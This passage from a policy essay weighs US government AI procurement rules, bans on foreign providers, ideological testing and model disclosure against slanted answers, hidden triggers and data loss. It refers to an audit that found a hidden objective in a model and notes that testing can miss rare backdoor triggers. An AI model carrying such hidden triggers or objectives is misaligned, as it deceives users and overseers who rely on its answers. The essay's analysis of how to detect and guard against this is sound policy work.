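Vendors also don't have to apply the clause's foreign-control terms to fully open models, whose developers release their training data and code as well as their weights. Open-weight models such as Qwen are not exempt. The distinction is sensible because all the teams that found the hidden objective in Anthropic's audit had access to the training data. But it relies on developers publishing the data they actually used, which is expensive to check.

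Nvidia objected to the June draft's broader duties for suppliers, arguing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA partly agreed, and subcontractors now have to meet the clause's terms only if they handle government data. Nvidia is right about confidentiality, but the developer is the company that matters for slant and hidden triggers, so a rule based only on who handles the data would miss those problems.

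Testing for ideology also gives the buyer power over the model. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA cut most mentions of that phrase from its clause, but vendors must still supply related documents and testing methods on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said "ideological content could mean very different things to different people" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said an official could still try to coerce a vendor, though he thought the final text left less room for this than earlier drafts.

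A German agency that buys an American model has some reason to care about American purchasing rules. If a provider adjusts its model to comply with them, foreign customers may get the adjusted version too, because training one model is cheaper than training two. This pressure is much weaker than China's, because the rules apply only to sales to the government and a vendor can often comply by adding a special system prompt. The clause also requires accuracy rather than a particular political line. Even so, the rules give the American government more direct influence over a model's answers than the CLOUD Act or Section 702 does.

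### Matching the rule to the harm

| Rule | Slanted answers | Triggered behaviour | Data loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on one company's app | Keeps that app's answers out of the office | Same | Strong protection from that company, unless staff use their own phones |
| Ban on a company's models and products built on them | Works for that company, if vendors know what they are selling | Works even if no test can find the trigger | Strong protection from that company, but adds little for offline copies |
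| Testing by the government | Finds broad slant, whoever the provider is | Likely to miss rare triggers | No help |
| Disclosure of the underlying model | Tells buyers what to test for | Lets buyers react when someone finds a trigger | Little help unless it also names the host |
| Local hosting | Removes the provider's filters and hidden instructions | Stops targeting by account | Strong protection from the provider |

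A ban works without anyone having to detect a problem. A foreign ministry could test a model for years without finding the one phrase that makes it misbehave, but it can decline to use the model. Testing, however, can find slant in a French or American model that no government would ban, and it doesn't require deciding in advance which countries are hostile.

A ban on downloaded weights would be excessive for the council's questions about bins and parking, and the Czech rule would be enough to keep residents' data from DeepSeek. The American approach is easier to defend for a ministry that negotiates with Beijing, but the order should then cover Qwen and Kimi too.

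Bans and purchasing rules both depend on buyers knowing which model they have. China already requires apps to display the name of the registered model they use, but an American agency often has to rely on what its vendor says. Requiring every vendor to name its underlying model would probably do more to help the government enforce the DeepSeek order than adding a few more companies to the list.
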